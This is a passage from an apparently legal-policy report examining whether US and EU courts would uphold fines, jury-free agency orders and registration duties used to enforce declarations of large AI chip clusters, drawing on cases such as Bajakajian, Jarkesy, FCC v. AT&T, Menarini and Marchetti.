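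The Eleventh Circuit examined Schwarzbaum's penalties account by account. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Eleventh Circuit finds some FBAR penalties are excessive*, it struck down three of the 23, each a $100,000 penalty on an account that had never held more than about $16,000. Baker McKenzie's *United States*, a note on the case, reports that the court upheld about $12 million in other penalties, some because they were in proportion to the account balance.

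This favours fines based on the value of the hidden hardware. A fine of half the value of the example firm's chips, about $312 million, would be fairly easy to defend under the Eleventh Circuit's approach. A fine of twice the value is riskier, and a fine of 3% of turnover would be 4.8 times the value. Turnover-based fines also raise a further problem in American courts, which compare the fine with the gravity of the offence. Hiding 20,000 chips is no graver an offence when the firm also has a large advertising business. The Supreme Court did not decide whether an offender's wealth is relevant, because Bajakajian did not argue that his was.

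The Supreme Court has also never decided whether the ban on excessive fines protects companies. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, notes that the Court expressly left the question open in 1989. Colorado's highest court held in 2019 that the ban protects them, in a case about Dami Hospitality, a small motel company that owed daily fines for lacking workers' compensation insurance. The court reasoned that the ban restrains the government and that an excessive fine can harm a company just as it can a person, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Excessive Fines Clause Applies to Corporations*. A compute authority should assume that other courts will agree.

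The same judgment helps authorities that fine by the day. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that supported Dami in court, reports that the judges would assess only whether each daily fine was excessive, not the total. Under that approach, a $1 million daily fine would be 0.16% of the value of the example firm's chips, but almost twice the value of 17 H100s, worth $530,000, that a university forgot to declare. This is only one state's approach, and a federal court might well look at the total.

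### Proportionality in Europe

Article 49 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights states that the severity of penalties "must not be disproportionate to the criminal offence". The Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they carry out EU law. Calling a fine administrative does not by itself exempt it from this rule, because European courts also consider the nature of the offence and the severity of the penalty. Proportionality is also a general principle of EU law, so it limits milder penalties too.

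The Court of Justice has ruled against heavy fines for undeclared cash in two cases closely parallel to Bajakajian. In *Chmielewski* (2015), it held that a Hungarian fine of 60% of a traveller's undeclared cash was disproportionate. The fine was meant to punish the failure to declare, not a possible crime connected to the money, and officials could already detain the cash while they investigated. In *Zheng* (2018), Spain had fined a passenger €91,900 for leaving the country with €92,900 in undeclared cash. The Court rejected the Spanish law, which allowed fines of up to twice the undeclared sum.

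| Case | What the person did not report | Penalty as a share of its value | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bajakajian | Cash leaving the United States | 100% | Excessive |
| Schwarzbaum, one small account | A foreign bank account | More than 600% | Excessive |
| Chmielewski | Cash entering Hungary | 60% | Disproportionate |
| Zheng | Cash leaving Spain | 99% | Disproportionate |

At 60% of the hardware's value, the example firm would owe $375 million. Even that would be too much if judges treated chips like cash. It would also deter a $200 million gain only if the probability of detection were above 53%. But European judges accept much larger fines for conduct they regard as harmful. In 2024 the Court of Justice upheld a €2.42 billion competition fine on Google for favouring its own shopping service. The fine judges would accept would therefore depend largely on whether the authority could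 persuade them that an undeclared cluster is dangerous in itself.

### Juries and agency fines

The SEC fined George Jarkesy, an investment adviser, and his firm $300,000 for fraud after a hearing before its own administrative law judge. In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Jarkesy et al* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that they had a right to a jury. The Seventh Amendment preserves jury trials in "Suits at common law", meaning cases of the kind that courts of law traditionally heard. The majority gave most weight to the remedy, because historically only those courts could impose a penalty meant to punish or deter rather than restore what the victim lost. The SEC's charges also closely resembled the common-law claim of fraud.

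Cases involving "public rights" are an exception, and Congress may let agencies decide them without a jury. They include cases about taxes, immigration and some aspects of customs law. In *Atlas Roofing* (1977), the Supreme Court also applied the exception to fines on employers for breaking workplace safety rules. The *Jarkesy* majority distinguished that case because the safety rules resembled a building code and did not derive from the common law. It declined to decide whether later judgments had overruled *Atlas Roofing*.

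A fine designed to deter the example firm is clearly the kind of remedy that calls for a jury, so an agency could impose it without one only under the exception. Whether the exception applies might depend on the charge. Failing to file a declaration breaches a new regulatory duty, much like those in the safety rules. Declaring only 2,000 of 20,000 chips is closer to fraud, which the majority described as "misrepresenting or concealing material facts". An authority that wanted to avoid a jury would then have a reason to bring the less serious charge of failing to file.

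The government could also rely on Congress's power over foreign commerce. The Jarkesy majority approved of a 1909 decision that let customs officials fine steamship companies without a jury because Congress has complete power over what enters the country. This argument is probably stronger for export-control fines than for fines for failing to register chips that stay in the United States.

### The telephone companies' case

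The Supreme Court returned to the subject in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc.* (2026). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had ordered AT&T to pay about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million for failing to protect their customers' location data. Both companies paid, then argued that they should have had a jury. One appeals court agreed with AT&T, and another rejected Verizon's claim.

On 4 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the FCC because the agency's orders do not oblige anyone to pay. The FCC cannot seize a company's assets, charge interest on an unpaid order, or use the order against the company in other proceedings. To collect, the Justice Department has to sue within five years and prove the whole case again before a jury, which ignores the FCC's findings. The SEC, by contrast, could take its penalties directly from people's wages.

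Congress could give a compute authority the same powers as the FCC. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), a legal analysis for Congress, at least eleven other federal statutes may use a similar procedure. But under the ruling, companies can safely ignore an order to pay a fine until they are sued. The Congressional Research Service says more companies may do so, though the cost of a trial and the risk to their reputations may deter some. It also notes that the Justice Department might decline a case because it lacks resources or has other priorities.

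Late payment and Justice Department decisions not to sue would each weaken deterrence. If the example firm can earn 5% a year on its money, a $2 billion fine paid five years late, without interest, costs it only about $1.57 billion in today's money. If the Justice Department also sues in only 80% of cases, the effective detection probability falls from 0.1 to 0.08. With both effects, the fine would have to be about $3.2 billion to deter a $200 million gain. Congress could reduce the second problem by letting the compute authority bring its own lawsuits.

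The authority could still damage the firm's reputation immediately. The Supreme Court rejected AT&T and Verizon's argument that damage to their reputations entitled them to a jury. The authority might therefore worry investors years before a trial by publishing an order stating that a firm had concealed 20,000 chips.

The administrative-judge model in the chemical weapons rules looks more vulnerable to challenge than the FCC's model. Under Title 22 of the U.S. Code, an unpaid penalty accrues interest, and the court that enforces it may not reconsider whether the order was valid. The FCC's orders have neither feature. Nobody appears to have challenged the chemical weapons procedure, perhaps because the largest penalty on record is $35,000. A firm facing a $2 billion order would challenge it, and the government would have to rely heavily on *Atlas Roofing*.

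Congress could avoid the risk by requiring the authority to sue in federal court from the start, or by letting the firm choose between an administrative judge and a court. After the Jarkesy ruling, some members of Congress proposed such a choice for agency cases. The Congressional Research Service thinks the FCC ruling gives the idea some support, since a firm that chooses the agency has arguably waived its right to a jury.

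In *Tull v. United States* (1987), the Supreme Court held that a jury must decide whether a company is liable for a civil penalty but that the judge may decide how much it owes. A jury would therefore decide whether the example firm had left out a cluster, and the judge would choose between $2 million and $2 billion. An open trial might reveal where the chips are and what they do, unless the judge sealed that evidence.

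Orders that do not demand money raise fewer difficulties. Judges historically issued injunctions without juries, so an order to declare a cluster would probably not require one. The same may be true of a ban on buying chips, though a firm could argue that a ban meant only to punish it is in effect a penalty.

### Court review and double punishment in Europe

European agencies can impose heavy fines themselves if a court can review them fully. The leading case, *Menarini* (2011), began when Italy's competition authority fined a maker of diabetes tests €6 million. The European Court of Human Rights held that the fine was criminal in nature because of its size and purpose, so the company had a right to a fair trial. The authority could still impose the fine before any trial, as long as the company could then appeal to a court able to examine every question of fact and law and to change the penalty.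 The judges found that the Italian courts had provided this review.

A court reviewing a compute fine would therefore have to decide for itself whether two halls formed one cluster, rather than defer to the authority's engineers. The AI Act formally meets this standard, since the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the European Commission's fines on model providers. Delay also helps a firm less than under the FCC's procedure, because a company that appeals against a Commission fine normally has to pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee.

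The EU Charter also bars a second criminal punishment for the same offence. Offences count as the same if they rest on the same facts, even if the punishments come under different laws. In *bpost* (2022), the postal regulator and the competition authority had both fined a Belgian postal company over the same discounts. The Court of Justice accepted that two authorities may both act if they pursue different aims under clear rules, coordinate their cases and run them close together in time, and keep the total penalty proportionate.

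Coordination is harder across borders. Italy fined Volkswagen €5 million in 2016 over its diesel emissions, and Germany fined it €1 billion in 2018. Volkswagen accepted the German fine, which became final while the company was still appealing against the Italian one. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that the Italian fine could not stand unless the authorities had coordinated, which they apparently had not. A firm with undeclared chips in several member states could exploit this by quickly accepting a small fine in one country and then arguing that the others can no longer fine it. The argument would fail if each country punished only the failure to declare clusters on its own territory, because each fine would then concern different facts.

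American law is more permissive. In *Hudson v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to charge bankers who had already paid civil penalties for the same conduct. A compute law could therefore combine a civil penalty with a prosecution, as the chemical weapons act does.

### When a declaration is a confession

A duty to register can force people to report their own crimes. In the 1960s, federal law required professional gamblers to register and pay a special tax, although most states banned gambling and the tax authorities passed the names to prosecutors. In *Marchetti v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court held that the privilege against self-incrimination was a complete defence for a gambler who had not registered. It reached the same result in *Haynes v. United States* (1968) for a man with an unregistered sawn-off shotgun, because the duty to register fell mainly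 on people who had obtained such weapons illegally.

A compute register would cover every owner above the threshold, and most of them would have broken no law. But registering could incriminate an owner who had bought smuggled chips. Congress solved this problem for guns in 1968 by forbidding prosecutors to use a registration as evidence of an earlier or simultaneous offence, and the Supreme Court upheld the new law in 1971. A compute law could give the same protection permanently, and the smuggling itself would remain punishable.

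The example firm could not use this defence, because American corporations have no privilege against self-incrimination. The Supreme Court established this in 1906, and the Colorado judges in Dami's case repeated that the privilege is purely personal. The firm would have to declare its chips even if doing so proved that it had broken export controls.

A company's executives do have the privilege against self-incrimination. An executive who holds company records must hand them over, even if the records incriminate the executive, but can refuse to testify about what happened to missing records. An executive who hid a cluster might also refuse to sign a declaration about it. The law should therefore place the duty to declare on the company, which would have to find someone else to sign. A sole trader with three servers is not legally separate from the business and could claim the privilege directly.

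EU law gives companies slightly more protection against self-incrimination. Since *Orkem* (1989), a company under investigation has had to hand over documents and answer factual questions, even if the answers help prove its guilt, but it need not answer questions that would make it admit the breach. An authority could ask the example firm how many chips it keeps at an address and when they arrived, but could not make it admit that it had left them out of its declaration to avoid monitoring. Individuals have a broader right to silence, which the Court of Justice confirmed in a 2021 insider trading case.

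### Fair notice of a technical threshold

A company can also escape a fine if it could not have known what the law required. In 1995 a federal appeals court in Washington cancelled a $25,000 fine on General Electric for how it disposed of a toxic chemical. The judges accepted the Environmental Protection Agency's reading of its rules as reasonable, but found the rules so unclear that a company reading them in good faith could not have identified that meaning with "ascertainable certainty". The Supreme Court applied a similar principle in 2012, when it set aside the Federal Communications Commission's action against broadcasters over brief swearing and nudity. The agency had tightened its policy after the broadcasts.

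European law likewise requires offences to be foreseeable, though it expects businesses to take legal advice. A rule can be technical or complicated and still be clear enough for a specialist company.

A compute threshold could fail this test in several ways. If a law set its limit in operations per second without naming the number format, an operator could be just under the limit in 16-bit arithmetic but well over it in 8-bit, where a chip can count for twice as much. The phrase "in the same place" could mean a room, a building or a campus. The MIRI draft also lets its technical body lower the threshold, so national law would have to require publication of each change and give owners time to file before any penalty began.

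The authority could publish a list of common chips with their values in H100-equivalents, and worked examples for linked buildings. It could also answer operators' questions in writing and be bound by its answers. These measures would mostly protect owners near the limit, not the example firm.
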